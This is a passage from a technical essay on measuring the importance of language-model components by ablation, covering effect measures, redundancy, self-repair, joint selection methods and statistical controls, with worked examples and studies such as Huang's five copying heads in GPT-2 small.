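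Effects can also look more localised when measured in probability than in logits. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and measured how concentrated the effects were at the last token of the subject's name. The ratio used to measure this was 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference with one way of corrupting the prompt, and 1.74 and 0.77 with another.

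Perplexity magnifies large failures because it is the exponential of the average loss per token. If each removal raised the loss by 1, perplexity would multiply by about 2.7 at every step. On a linear axis, the first nine of twelve removals would account for only 5% of the total rise, and the steady increase in loss would look like a sudden collapse.

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) set four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B to zero, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from about 18 to 1.6 million, which is a rise in loss from 2.9 to 14.3. Removing three neurons from Gemma-7B raised perplexity from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹, or loss from 2.3 to 50. Both models are useless after the ablation, since even guessing uniformly over Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of only 11.8. Their perplexities still differ by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁵, but this difference is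 weak evidence of how many components matter. Removing any three of Llama's four neurons raised the loss by at most 0.33, so its steep rise comes from an interaction among the neurons, not just from the use of perplexity. The next section discusses this interaction.

Researchers have had a similar argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of measure could explain these jumps, because token-level probabilities improve smoothly where accuracy jumps. However, some jumps remain when the measure changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Gu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies and found sharp transitions in the loss as well. Plotting the margin or log-probability alongside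 accuracy would show whether a sharp drop in an ablation curve also appears in those measures.

### When accuracy hides a large effect

Accuracy can also stay flat while the margin shrinks almost to zero. In the example, removing 14 of the 20 leading components cuts the margin from 3 logits to 0.2 without changing the prediction. Huang ranked heads by log-probability partly for this reason, since GPT-2 small already got 99.5% of the copying prompts right.

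Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found two cases in real models. In the first, Xu ablated five heads in OLMoE 1B-7B that attend to the giver's name in the task with Alice and Bob. The average logit difference between the right and wrong names fell from 3.95 to 0.95, but accuracy hardly changed. In the second, OLMo 1B had to complete a date range with a year later than the starting one. Ablating five heads lowered the logit difference by 1.98 and accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

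Xu suggests that one set of heads in OLMoE determines which token wins and another determines by how much. The additive example produces the same pattern without two such sets, because subtracting 3 logits from an average margin of 3.95 still leaves the right name ahead. The two measures also compare the right name with different words. The intact OLMoE gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but ranks it first on only 58.6%, because other words often outrank both names. Heads that affect those other words could change accuracy without changing the difference between the names.

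### How different prompts blur a cliff

Most studies report accuracy over many prompts. If the contributions are the same on each prompt, accuracy after k removals is the share of prompts whose margin is larger than D(k).

Suppose every prompt in a test set has the 6,020 contributions from the example. If all the margins are 3, accuracy falls from 100% to zero at the 16th removal. If the margins are instead spread evenly between 1 and 5, which keeps the average at 3, accuracy stays at 100% for the first five removals. It then falls by five percentage points with each removal until it reaches 25% at k = 20. The remaining prompts have margins between 4 and 5, so they flip gradually over the next 1,000 removals from the tail.

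The contributions are identical in both test sets, but the curve drops sharply for one and gradually for the other. A gradual drop can therefore come from varied prompts rather than evenly spread importance. Prompts built from a single template, like Xu's 500 name sentences, probably have more similar margins than ordinary text and so tend to produce sharper drops. Plotting the average margin avoids this effect because, under additivity, the average falls by D(k) however much the prompts' starting margins vary.

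### How the axis changes the picture

The example's fall from 10 to 6 looks vertical on a linear axis that runs to 6,020, because it takes up only the first 0.33% of the width. The tail's share is then lost gradually over the rest of the axis.

A logarithmic axis nearly reverses this impression. The first 20 removals fill about a third of the width, so the fall looks gradual. The logit barely moves between k = 20 and k = 200, from 6 to 5.82. It then drops steeply from about 5 to zero in the last fifth of the width, because the axis compresses 5,000 removals into that space, even though each component removed there contributes only 0.001.

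A percentage axis makes the curve depend on how finely the researcher divides the model. If each tail component in the example were split into ten parts contributing 0.0001 each, the 20 leading components would make up 0.033% of all components instead of 0.33%. The curve would look ten times as steep, even though the model hadn't changed. This matters when Qin and colleagues compare the three neurons they removed from a 72-billion-parameter model with a total of over 1.1 billion, because any handful of neurons is a tiny percentage of a total that large.

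*Thought Anchors* (2025) found a more gradual curve in a model with 1,920 attention heads. It tested "receiver heads", which focus on a few earlier sentences in the model's reasoning. Ablating 128 of them (7% of all heads) made no significant difference to accuracy on maths problems, and ablating 256 (13%) caused only a small drop. Ablating 512 (27%) lowered accuracy from 64% to 28%, while ablating 512 other heads lowered it to 37%. The last drop looks abrupt on a logarithmic axis, where the three points are evenly spaced, but less so on a linear axis, where the step from 256 to 512 heads covers half the distance from zero. The small gap between receiver heads and other heads doesn't prove that importance is evenly spread, because the heads were not ranked by their effect on accuracy. Such a ranking might have given a steeper curve.

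### Why raw logits can mislead

So far, the example has ignored the final normalisation (the division by σ). Removing components usually makes the final vector shorter, so σ falls and the model scales up what remains. Suppose that removing 16 leading components leaves the answer's logit at 6.8 and the rival's at 7 before rescaling, and that σ falls by 40%. Dividing both by 0.6 gives 11.3 and 11.7. The answer's logit has risen from 10 to 11.3, even though the model now prefers the rival.

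Raw logits also include any amount added equally to every token's logit, and their scale often differs between models, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes. In GPT-2, a typical answer's raw logit is about −78, so the percentage of it that an ablation removes is meaningless.

Oskin measures damage by the margin for these reasons. The choice hardly mattered in the model trained for that paper, where the raw logit and the margin disagreed about the direction of the effect in 3% of cases at the median k. They disagreed in 39% of cases in the original GPT-2 and 30% in OLMo-2 1B. GPT-2's margin fell steadily along the curve, but its raw logits gave results that looked impossible. At four steps, removing more components appeared to do less damage, and the overall effect had the opposite sign from the one its contributions predicted.

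Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the margin, but rescaling the logits does. In the example, rescaling turns a margin of −0.2 into −0.33. The sign stays the same, so the flip point is reliable, but the size of the drop may not be. Holding σ at its value in the intact run, as McGrath and colleagues did when calculating contributions, solves this problem for direct contributions.

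The margin also depends on how much the removed components added to the rival. Suppose each of the 20 leading components adds 0.2 to the answer and 0.15 to the rival. Removing all of them lowers the answer to 6 and the rival to 4, so the answer still wins by 2. This overlap is realistic, because losing tokens also received most of the winner's net push in Oskin's models. Even a ranking by contribution to the margin can change during an ablation if another token becomes the strongest rival.

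### Reading a share from the curve

If contributions add, a curve in logits or margin gives the top k components' share of a stated total, which is D(k) divided by that total. In the example, the top 20 components supply 4 of the answer's 10 logits, or 40%, while the top 15 supply all of the margin of 3. One researcher could correctly report that 15 components cover the whole margin, and another that it takes 5,020 to reach 90% of the logit. The figure of 15 depends on how close the rival was as well as on how concentrated the contributions are.

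An accuracy curve shows on how many prompts the removed contributions exceed the margin. It doesn't show by how much they exceed it, or how much remains in the tail. In the example, accuracy is zero at k = 20, although 60% of the answer's logit remains.

In a real model, a share read this way can be too small. Oskin found that removing the top 4, 16 and 64 components lowered the answer's logit by 42%, 50% and 47% of the predicted amount, so the shortfall stayed at about half as k grew. The curve therefore keeps roughly its additive shape but is about half as deep as expected. In that model, a measured fall of 2 logits could come from removing components that contribute about 4.

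## When effects do not add: redundancy and compensation

In real models, the effect of removing several components together often differs from the sum of their individual effects. Two components may do the same job, so removing either one alone changes nothing. They may also depend on each other, so removing one does as much damage as removing both. A ranking can then miss components that matter, and a top-k curve can give a wrong estimate of how many there are.

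### Measuring an interaction

The interaction of two components is their joint effect minus the sum of their single effects:

$$I(a,b) = \text{effect}(\{a,b\}) - \text{effect}(\{a\}) - \text{effect}(\{b\})$$

The interaction is zero when effects add. A harmful ablation lowers the margin, so its effect is negative. A negative interaction therefore means that removing both components does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, and a positive interaction means that it does less.

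Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, measured this quantity for pairs of attention heads in three layers of GPT-2 small. They replaced each head's attention pattern with its pattern on a prompt with "he" and "she" swapped, and measured the effect on gender bias in the model's completions. The joint effects differed clearly from the sums of the individual effects, so they argue that researchers can't assume additivity in general.

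Whether two components interact also depends on the output measure. Suppose the margin is 3, removing either component lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 4. If there are only two candidate tokens, removing one component lowers the answer's probability from 95% to 73%, a fall of 22 percentage points. Removing both lowers it to 27%, a fall of 68 points, whereas the two separate effects sum to 44. The interaction is zero in the margin and −24 points in probability.

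### When either component is enough, or both are needed

Suppose two components together add 4 to the margin. They could do this in at least three ways.

| How the two combine | Remove a | Remove b | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 2 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Either one is enough (OR) | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Both are needed (AND) | −4 | −4 | −4 | +4 |

Removing both components has the same effect in every row, so a joint ablation alone can't distinguish the rows. Single ablations can, but in the last two rows their effects add up to 0 and −8, instead of the joint effect of −4.

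Ranking components by single ablation puts the OR pair at the bottom, alongside components that do nothing. It puts the AND pair at the top, which can make a behaviour look more concentrated than it is. For example, suppose twenty components form a chain in which each depends on the output of the one before. Removing any one destroys the behaviour, so the curve collapses at k = 1 as if a single component were responsible, even though the behaviour needs all twenty.

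Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, worked out which search methods find which of these arrangements. They studied connections between components, but the same logic applies to the components themselves. A search that starts from the intact model and removes parts finds every member of an AND group but can miss members of an OR group. A search that starts from a corrupted run, with activations from another prompt, and restores parts finds every member of an OR group but can miss members of an AND group, because restoring one member of a pair brings the behaviour back only if it is an OR pair.

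They solve this by running both searches. A connection that only the removal search finds belongs to an AND group, one that only the restoration search finds belongs to an OR group, and one that both find is additive. The two searches must be equally strict. Otherwise, some additive connections end up in the wrong group. In the models they tested, OR groups typically joined backup routes for the same function, while AND groups often joined routes for different functions that were all necessary.

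### Nine components, any three of which are enough

Redundancy can also involve many components at once. Suppose nine components each send the same signal to a later neuron, which responds fully if it receives at least three signals and not at all otherwise. Removing six of the nine changes nothing, but removing a seventh eliminates the behaviour.

The top-k curve is flat up to k = 6 and drops all at once at k = 7. All nine components are identical, so any order of removal gives the same curve, and the drop doesn't mean the seventh component matters more than the others. Removing any six or fewer components has no effect, so measuring components one at a time or in pairs wouldn't reveal the redundancy.

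It is also unclear how many components the behaviour depends on. Any three form a sufficient set and any seven form a necessary set, so there are 84 smallest sufficient sets and 36 smallest necessary ones. The count is 3 on a keep-k curve and 7 on a top-k curve.

A sharp, late drop in accuracy can therefore indicate redundancy. It can also come from a threshold in the measure, since accuracy in an additive model stays flat until the margin reaches zero. Plotting the margin distinguishes the two cases, because the margin falls with every removal in the additive model but stays constant until the seventh removal in the nine-component example.

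The four neurons that Qin and colleagues removed from Llama-3.2-1B are close to an OR group, in which any one member is enough to keep the model working. Removing any three of them did almost no damage, so nearly all of the rise in loss came from whichever neuron was removed last. A researcher who tested them only singly, in pairs or in threes would have found little.

Ordinary predictions can have several sufficient sets too. Oskin searched for small sets of components that could still produce a prediction when everything else at that position was set to zero, and ran each search from two different starting points. The two sets typically shared about 31% of their combined members, and a fifth of the pairs shared none.

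### Six neurons that make a model follow "an" with a vowel

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues tested every combination of removals in one small group of neurons. They first looked for MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly ranked as important on the same prompts, then ablated the groups they found. These groups explain part of the prediction on about a tenth of prompts, so many behaviours may not work this way. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, and promotes words that start with a vowel after the article "an". The intact model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but its top prediction becomes "crucial" when the six neurons are removed.

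They measured damage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact model's next-token probabilities, p, and the ablated model's, q:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the original and ablated models make identical predictions. On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Removing all 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers, except four that are active on most prompts, gave a median of only 3.15. Removing the six neurons alone therefore did more damage than removing them along with nearly 86,000 others, presumably because some of those others push the model towards wrong words when the six are missing. Keeping only the six and the four gave a median of 0.053.

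For the full test, they used 100 prompts on which the group had already proved both necessary and sufficient within its layers. They removed all the other MLP neurons in the six layers, again except for the four always-active ones, and ran the model with each of the 64 subsets of the six neurons. The mean divergence was 0.06 with all six present and 4.56 with none. Removing any single neuron left it between 0.06 and 0.07, so none of the six would have looked important in a ranking by single ablation.

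The strongest member is neuron 11888 in layer 14. Alone, it lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, and adding neuron 3846 from layer 5 lowers it to 0.07, almost the same as with the full group. But the divergence also stays low when only neuron 11888 is missing. Even two of the other five, neuron 3846 and neuron 14182 from layer 12, keep it at about 0.2. Removing 11888 and 3846 together raises the divergence to 0.65, and removing 14182 as well raises it to 2.20.

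Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which neurons make unequal and partly interchangeable contributions. Such voting doesn't require any neuron to change its behaviour when another is missing. Suppose each neuron adds a fixed amount to the lead, in logits, that vowel-initial words have over all other words. The divergence is then roughly

$$0.06 + \log\big(1 + e^{-\text{lead}}\big)$$

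where 0.06 is the damage from removing the rest of the six layers. This stays near 0.06 while the lead is large and rises steadily once the lead is negative. Suppose the full group gives a lead of 9.2, with 4.6 of it from neuron 11888, 4.4 from 3846, 2.0 from 14182 and 2.7 from the other three together. (These add up to more than 9.2 because the model prefers other words by 4.5 when all six are missing.)

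| Neurons kept | Measured divergence | Additive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| All but 11888 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.07 |
| 11888 and 3846 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 3846 and 14182 | about 0.2 | 0.20 |
| All but 11888 and 3846 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 11888 only | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| All but 11888, 3846 and 14182 | 2.20 | 2.01 |
| None | 4.56 | 4.57 |

A close match is weak evidence that the neurons' effects on the lead add, because the fit has six adjustable numbers and only eight measurements. But it shows that the redundancy could come entirely from a lead much larger than the model needs, without any interaction between those effects. Measuring the lead for the same 64 subsets would settle whether the effects add.

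Other groups found by the same method are much more sensitive to the loss of a single neuron. One group of seven neurons helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing one of them, neuron 6134 in layer 23, raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Both groups are necessary as a whole by the same test, so a necessary group may or may not contain a neuron that is necessary on its own.

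### Self-repair

Redundancy in the "an" group could be a matter of spare capacity. In other cases, components measurably change what they contribute after an ablation, and part of the expected damage disappears. This is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to the answer's logit. If ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3:

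$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{contribution} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

Researchers first saw this in the task with Alice and Bob. After they ablated the heads that normally copy the right name, other heads, which they called backup heads, started to copy it. McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 when they ablated whole layers. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was ablated. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the logit of the model's preferred token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

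One suggested cause of compensation was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out for their model because it had been trained without dropout. They also warned that ranking components by the effect of ablating them doesn't fully reflect how the intact model works. This directly challenges the premise that the ranking tracks causal importance.

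Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary text, found self-repair in the later layers of several models, and identified two sources of it. The repair was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, other parts of the model might make up for almost none of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another.

One source of compensation is the final normalisation, which divides by a scale σ that can change when a head is removed. If an answer's logit is 12, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head lowers σ by 2%, the logit becomes about 11.5 × 1.02 = 11.73. It falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for around 30% of compensation on average, which they describe as a rough indication. Measuring the answer's margin over an alternative would avoid most of this effect.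 If the head adds 0.5 to a margin of 3, the same rescaling leaves 2.5 × 1.02 = 2.55, a fall of 0.45.

The other source of self-repair is a set of neurons that partly cancel what earlier components add. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Ablating the early component also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the difference looks like repair. A few neurons often accounted for much of the effect in the last MLP layer, but they differed from prompt to prompt. In one small model, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens tested. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

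These two accounts of self-repair affect a ranking in opposite ways. If a backup takes over after the ablation, ablation understates how much the intact model uses the component. If a neuron was already cancelling most of the component's output in the intact model, ablation correctly gives the net effect as 0.3, and the contribution of 1 overstates that effect.

Rushing and Nanda thought that self-repair would rarely ruin a search for important components. A few components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out when self-repair hides much of their effect. This holds when the repair is partial and similar across components. If other components fully compensate for an ablated component, it disappears from the ranking, and components near the cut-off can be wrongly included or excluded.

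### What removing the leading components costs

Self-repair can explain why removing the leading components of Oskin's model caused only 42% to 50% of the predicted logit loss. Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components computing something different once the others are removed.

The compensation may be larger than these figures, because removing a component also removes input that later components depend on, which adds to the observed loss. But the figures use the raw logit, so they include any rescaling by the final normalisation. They also come from a single model the size of GPT-2 small.

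The shortfall stays at about half of the predicted loss whether 4 components are removed or 64. This fits better with a response that grows in proportion to the loss than with a fixed number of backups, which should run out as more components are removed, making the shortfall a smaller share of the predicted loss. Rescaling could have a similar effect, so we can't tell from these figures alone where the response comes from.

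### Every ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu proposed a single explanation for self-repair in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They suggested that the components that seem to compensate were already working against the ablated one in the intact model, and that ablation simply releases this opposition. Ordinary ablation can't test this idea because it only compares the model with and without the component, so they varied the strength of a component's signal in steps.

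They used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed in only one attribute, and they kept only the pairs that the model judged correctly. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of the correct verdict's tokens (such as "true" and "True" for a true statement) minus the average logit of the wrong verdict's tokens.

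They called the neurons that carried the verdict most strongly the core. Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. With m as the midpoint between the two and Δ = a(x′) − a(x), the dose λ of any replacement value v is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal activation. At 0, the activation is halfway between its values on the two paired statements, so it no longer separates true from false. At −1, the neuron has its value from the opposite statement, so its signal is reversed.

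The dose of a standard ablation depends on the prompt. If a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is more than a full reversal. On the false statement the dose is +2, so the same ablation strengthens the neuron's signal. Replacing the activation with a dataset average gives a dose near 0 for a typical pair, but a large one for a pair with nearly equal activations, because the formula divides by their difference. A study that averages over prompts therefore mixes doses that the researcher didn't choose.

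### One or two neurons and their counterweights

The core was one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Reversing the core's signal removed 52.7% to 56.6% of the margin, and Ahmad and colleagues attribute that share of the total effect to the core. But they reversed the signal instead of removing it, and reversing every component would turn the margin into its negative, a loss of 200%. On that scale the core accounts for just over a quarter of the possible change, and on average the models still favoured the correct verdict with the core's signal reversed. That is still a large share for Llama's core, which is one of about 459,000 neurons.

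They then measured how much each of a set of later units supported the verdict at different doses of the core. A unit here is a neuron, a channel of a head or a similar direction in the model's weights. To measure its support, they replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement at the same strength of core signal, and recorded how much margin disappeared. Between doses of −1 and +1, this support E was close to a straight line:

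$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here *own* is the unit's support when the core's signal is absent, and γ describes how the unit responds to the core. If γ is positive, the unit passes the core's signal on and is called a relay. If γ is negative, the unit is called a counterweight.

A unit with own = −0.5 and γ = −1.5 has a support of −2 in the intact model, so it pushes against the verdict. Its support is −0.5 at a dose of 0 and +1 at a dose of −1. According to the equation, the unit follows the same rule in all three states, but a researcher who compared only the first two would see a gain of 1.5 and might conclude that the unit had begun to compensate.

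Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units downstream of the cores, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at +½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. A backup that switched on only after a certain amount of damage would instead have given a flat line followed by a rise. Slopes also tended to be steeper when the core's output lined up with the unit's input weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), which supports the idea that the response is built into the model's weights.

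They also applied the method to GPT-2 small on the task with Alice and Bob. Seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that the backup behaviour reported in that task was a coupling already active in the intact model.

The evidence against the idea of a switch is stronger than the evidence that all compensation is released opposition, because a unit can have a negative slope without opposing the answer in the intact model. For example, a head that normally adds 0.5 and adds 1.5 once the core's signal is gone has a slope of −1 and counts as a counterweight, even though it never opposed the answer. Most people would call it a backup that was already partly active.

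The law also has a narrow range. The main experiments cover one task, with a one-word answer read at one position. The 81 units were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other units. The response levels off beyond a full reversal, and zero ablation often lands in that region. Five doses are also too few to rule out a slight, smooth curve. However, the units were selected before any doses were applied, which guards against picking only those that happened to fit.

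Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, much less than the roughly 30% that Rushing and Nanda found. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because swapping an activation for its value on a similar statement doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector, and a margin is less sensitive to rescaling than a logit.

### Choosing components jointly

One response to these problems is to select the set as a whole. Bair and colleagues did this by greedy selection, choosing five heads one at a time and remeasuring the rest after each removal. If two components partly replace each other, removing one increases the other's effect, and the next measurement detects the increase.

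Yan and colleagues compared greedy selection with top-k ranking on their measure of gender bias. In GPT-2 medium, on one dataset, choosing 10% of the attention heads gave a score of 0.191 with top-k ranking and 0.208 with greedy selection. With 40% of the heads, the scores were 0.205 and 0.237. Top-k ranking therefore captured most of the effect with the first 10% of heads, and quadrupling the number added little to its score, while greedy selection continued to find useful heads.

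The greedy search took almost six hours, compared with under three minutes for the ranking. Yan and colleagues therefore designed a faster method that gives every component an adjustable setting between "untouched" and "fully replaced". It tunes all the settings at once by following the gradient, and a penalty pushes each setting to one end or the other. This took about a minute and a half and scored 0.203 and 0.233. Its lead over the top-k ranking generally widened in larger GPT-2 models. In Llama-3.2-1B the results were mixed at first, with the ranking ahead on one dataset at 10% of heads (0.450 against 0.366). At 40% the joint method's score had risen to 2.449, while the ranking's had fallen to 0.366, so adding more top-ranked heads had made their combined effect smaller.

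Greedy selection fails when redundancy is complete. In an OR pair, removing either member alone does no damage, so the first step gives no basis for choosing either. With the nine components above, the search would have to make six choices that do no damage before reaching one that does. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that considers only the 30 heads with the largest single effects and stops when the next head adds less than 5% of the damage done by the first. Both rules save time, but they exclude components that show no effect until others are removed too.

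Kadir and colleagues' results still show that a list of selected heads may mean little. They searched five models for heads that retrieve a website's address from a record in the prompt, using both greedy selection and a method that tested heads separately. Only three to five of the 20 heads chosen by separate testing were also in the greedy set, yet the researchers report that ablating either set did equal damage. Redundancy may explain this, but the methods also had different goals, since the separate tests favoured heads that affected retrieval more than other tasks. Each result comes from a single run per model.

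### Averaging over random sets

Another approach still gives each component one score, but estimates it by removing random sets of components and fitting a regression to the results, as Bair and colleagues did for attention heads. The score is the component's average effect when a random selection of others is also missing. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) checked how well such scores predict the margin in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*.

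They tested the scores on new random sets of components in three image classifiers, whose components are filters or rows of weights. The correlation between predicted and actual margins was 0.75, 0.65 and 0.76, compared with 0.52, 0.34 and 0.65 for scores from single ablations. A sum of fixed scores can therefore predict the effect of joint removals fairly well, even in networks whose components interact a lot. But fitting the scores took 50,000 to 200,000 ablations, and their accuracy depended on the share of components removed. In the third classifier, scores fitted with 5% of components removed had a correlation of 0.76 at that level but only 0.58 when 10% were removed. A top-k set is also far from random, because its components may all do related work.

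Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the choice of a removal level. Imagine removing all n components one at a time in a random order. A component's Shapley value is the average extra loss at the moment it is removed, over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\text{loss}(S \cup \{i\}) - \text{loss}(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain component i, and loss(S) is how much removing S lowers the margin. The values always add up to the loss from removing every component. Each value is also that component's average effect over random sets when the removal level is drawn uniformly from 0% to 100%.

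The table compares these scores on the earlier examples, with the behaviour worth 4 in each case. For the random sets, each of the other components is missing with the stated probability.

| Score for each component | OR pair | AND pair | Any three of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Random sets, 10% removed | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.0001 |
| Random sets, 50% removed | 2 | 2 | 0.44 |
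| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 0.44 |

At a removal level of 10%, the nine components still go undetected. At 50% they are detected, but the OR pair and the AND pair get the same score, as would two components that simply add 2 each. The Shapley value has the same limitation. It gives redundant components credit, but it doesn't show whether a behaviour would persist if one of them were removed.

Computing exact Shapley values requires the result for every subset. This is feasible for the 64 subsets of the "an" group, but not for hundreds of heads, where researchers have to sample random orders instead. Many of those samples measure the model with most of its components missing, and its behaviour in that state may be poor evidence about the intact model. For a group small enough to test in full, the full results are more informative than one score per component, because they show which neurons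 can replace each other and how many the model can lose while keeping the behaviour.

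## Controls: what the drop must exceed

Top-k ablation removes components a researcher picked because they looked important, and removing almost any component hurts performance somewhat. A drop in performance is therefore evidence about the chosen components only if it is larger than both the drop that selection alone would produce and the drop from removing similar components.

### Leading components made of noise

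Suppose a model has 1,000 components, and removing any one of them lowers the margin by 0.01 on average over all possible prompts. No component stands out. A researcher measures each effect on a limited sample of prompts, which adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each measurement. The ten components with the highest scores are simply those with the largest errors. The top 1% of a normal distribution lie about 2.665 standard deviations above its mean, so the ten appear to lower the margin by a total of

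$$10 \times (0.01 + 2.665 \times 0.05) \approx 1.43$$

On new prompts, the same ten components lower it by 0.10. The researcher would credit 1% of the components with 14% of the total importance, when they have only 1%.

Ablating the ten components together on the original prompts wouldn't reveal the mistake. If effects add, the average margin on those prompts does fall by 1.43, because these components happen to matter more for that sample. Comparing them with random sets on the same prompts wouldn't reveal it either. A random set of ten lowers the margin by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so the drop from the top ten is more than eight standard deviations above the random average.

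Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments that compare several treatments, describes it as the tendency of effects chosen for being large to overestimate the true effect. Picking the highest-scoring components can still be sensible. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), raw estimates should do well at choosing the best option, even though the winner's estimate is biased upwards. But it is a mistake to report a component's selection score as the size of its effect.

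A larger sample reduces the problem slowly. With 100 times as many prompts, the error shrinks to 0.005, but the top ten still appear to do more than twice their true damage. The usual solution is to rank components on one set of prompts and measure the drop on another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used 1,000 examples of each task to find the components and 200 others to test them. If both sets come from the same template, however, the split only removes sampling error and can't show whether the components matter for other versions of the task.

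### Five heads in GPT-2 small

Huang's experiment found five heads that affect word copying, and it shows how much a result can depend on details that papers rarely report. GPT-2 small was given sequences of common English words in the form "w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄. w₁ w₂ w₃" and had to continue with w₄. Huang ranked the model's 144 heads on 100 sequences and tested the top five on another 100.

The first problem was in the code that ablates a head, usually a hook, which is a short function that changes a model's activations while it runs. In each layer of GPT-2 small, twelve heads produce 64 numbers each. The attention block joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by a matrix, which mixes the heads together. An existing program that Huang audited set 64 of the 768 resulting numbers to zero after the multiplication, when each number already contained something from every head. It therefore removed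 part of all twelve heads instead of the whole of one.

The correct hook zeroes a head's 64 numbers before they reach the matrix. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the two hooks were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. The faulty ranking looks normal because the program still gives every head a score. Huang's code now tests that the hook zeroes the requested head, that it leaves the other heads' numbers unchanged, and that removing it restores the original output.

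Accuracy was too coarse for copying, where GPT-2 small already got 99.5% right. It was useless for simple additions, Huang's comparison task, because the model got 0% right and its accuracy couldn't fall. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

On the test sequences, ablating one of the five heads lowered the right word's log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats, which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang also drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five. None of these sets had as large an effect as the chosen five. The ranking had a correlation of 0.974 between the two halves of the data, so selection noise had little effect.

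| Average fall in log-probability per head (nats) | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| The five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Chosen heads: fall on copying minus fall on addition | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| p-value for that difference | 0.078 | 0.001 |

The last two rows test whether the heads matter more for copying than for addition. In GPT-2 small, ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right sum by 0.273 nats, about two-thirds of the effect on copying. The difference between the two effects was 0.139 nats, and random heads would produce one at least that large about 8% of the time. Huang then committed to reporting the result of a single repeat with 500 examples per task. In that repeat, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, with a p-value of 0.274. The difference was much clearer in DistilGPT2,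 a smaller version of the model, where the chosen heads were different.

Addition is a weak comparison task here because the intact GPT-2 small gives the right sum a probability of less than 0.1%. The model would not output that answer even before ablation, so making it slightly less likely does not damage an ability.

The results still support the claim that these five heads affect copying on new examples, and do so more than other heads in the same layers. They support the claim that the heads are specific to copying only in DistilGPT2. Huang ablated the heads one at a time and averaged the results, for the control sets as well, so the experiment can't show what happens when all five are missing. If some of the five can replace each other, removing them together could do more damage than the averages suggest.

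### Matching size, layer and type

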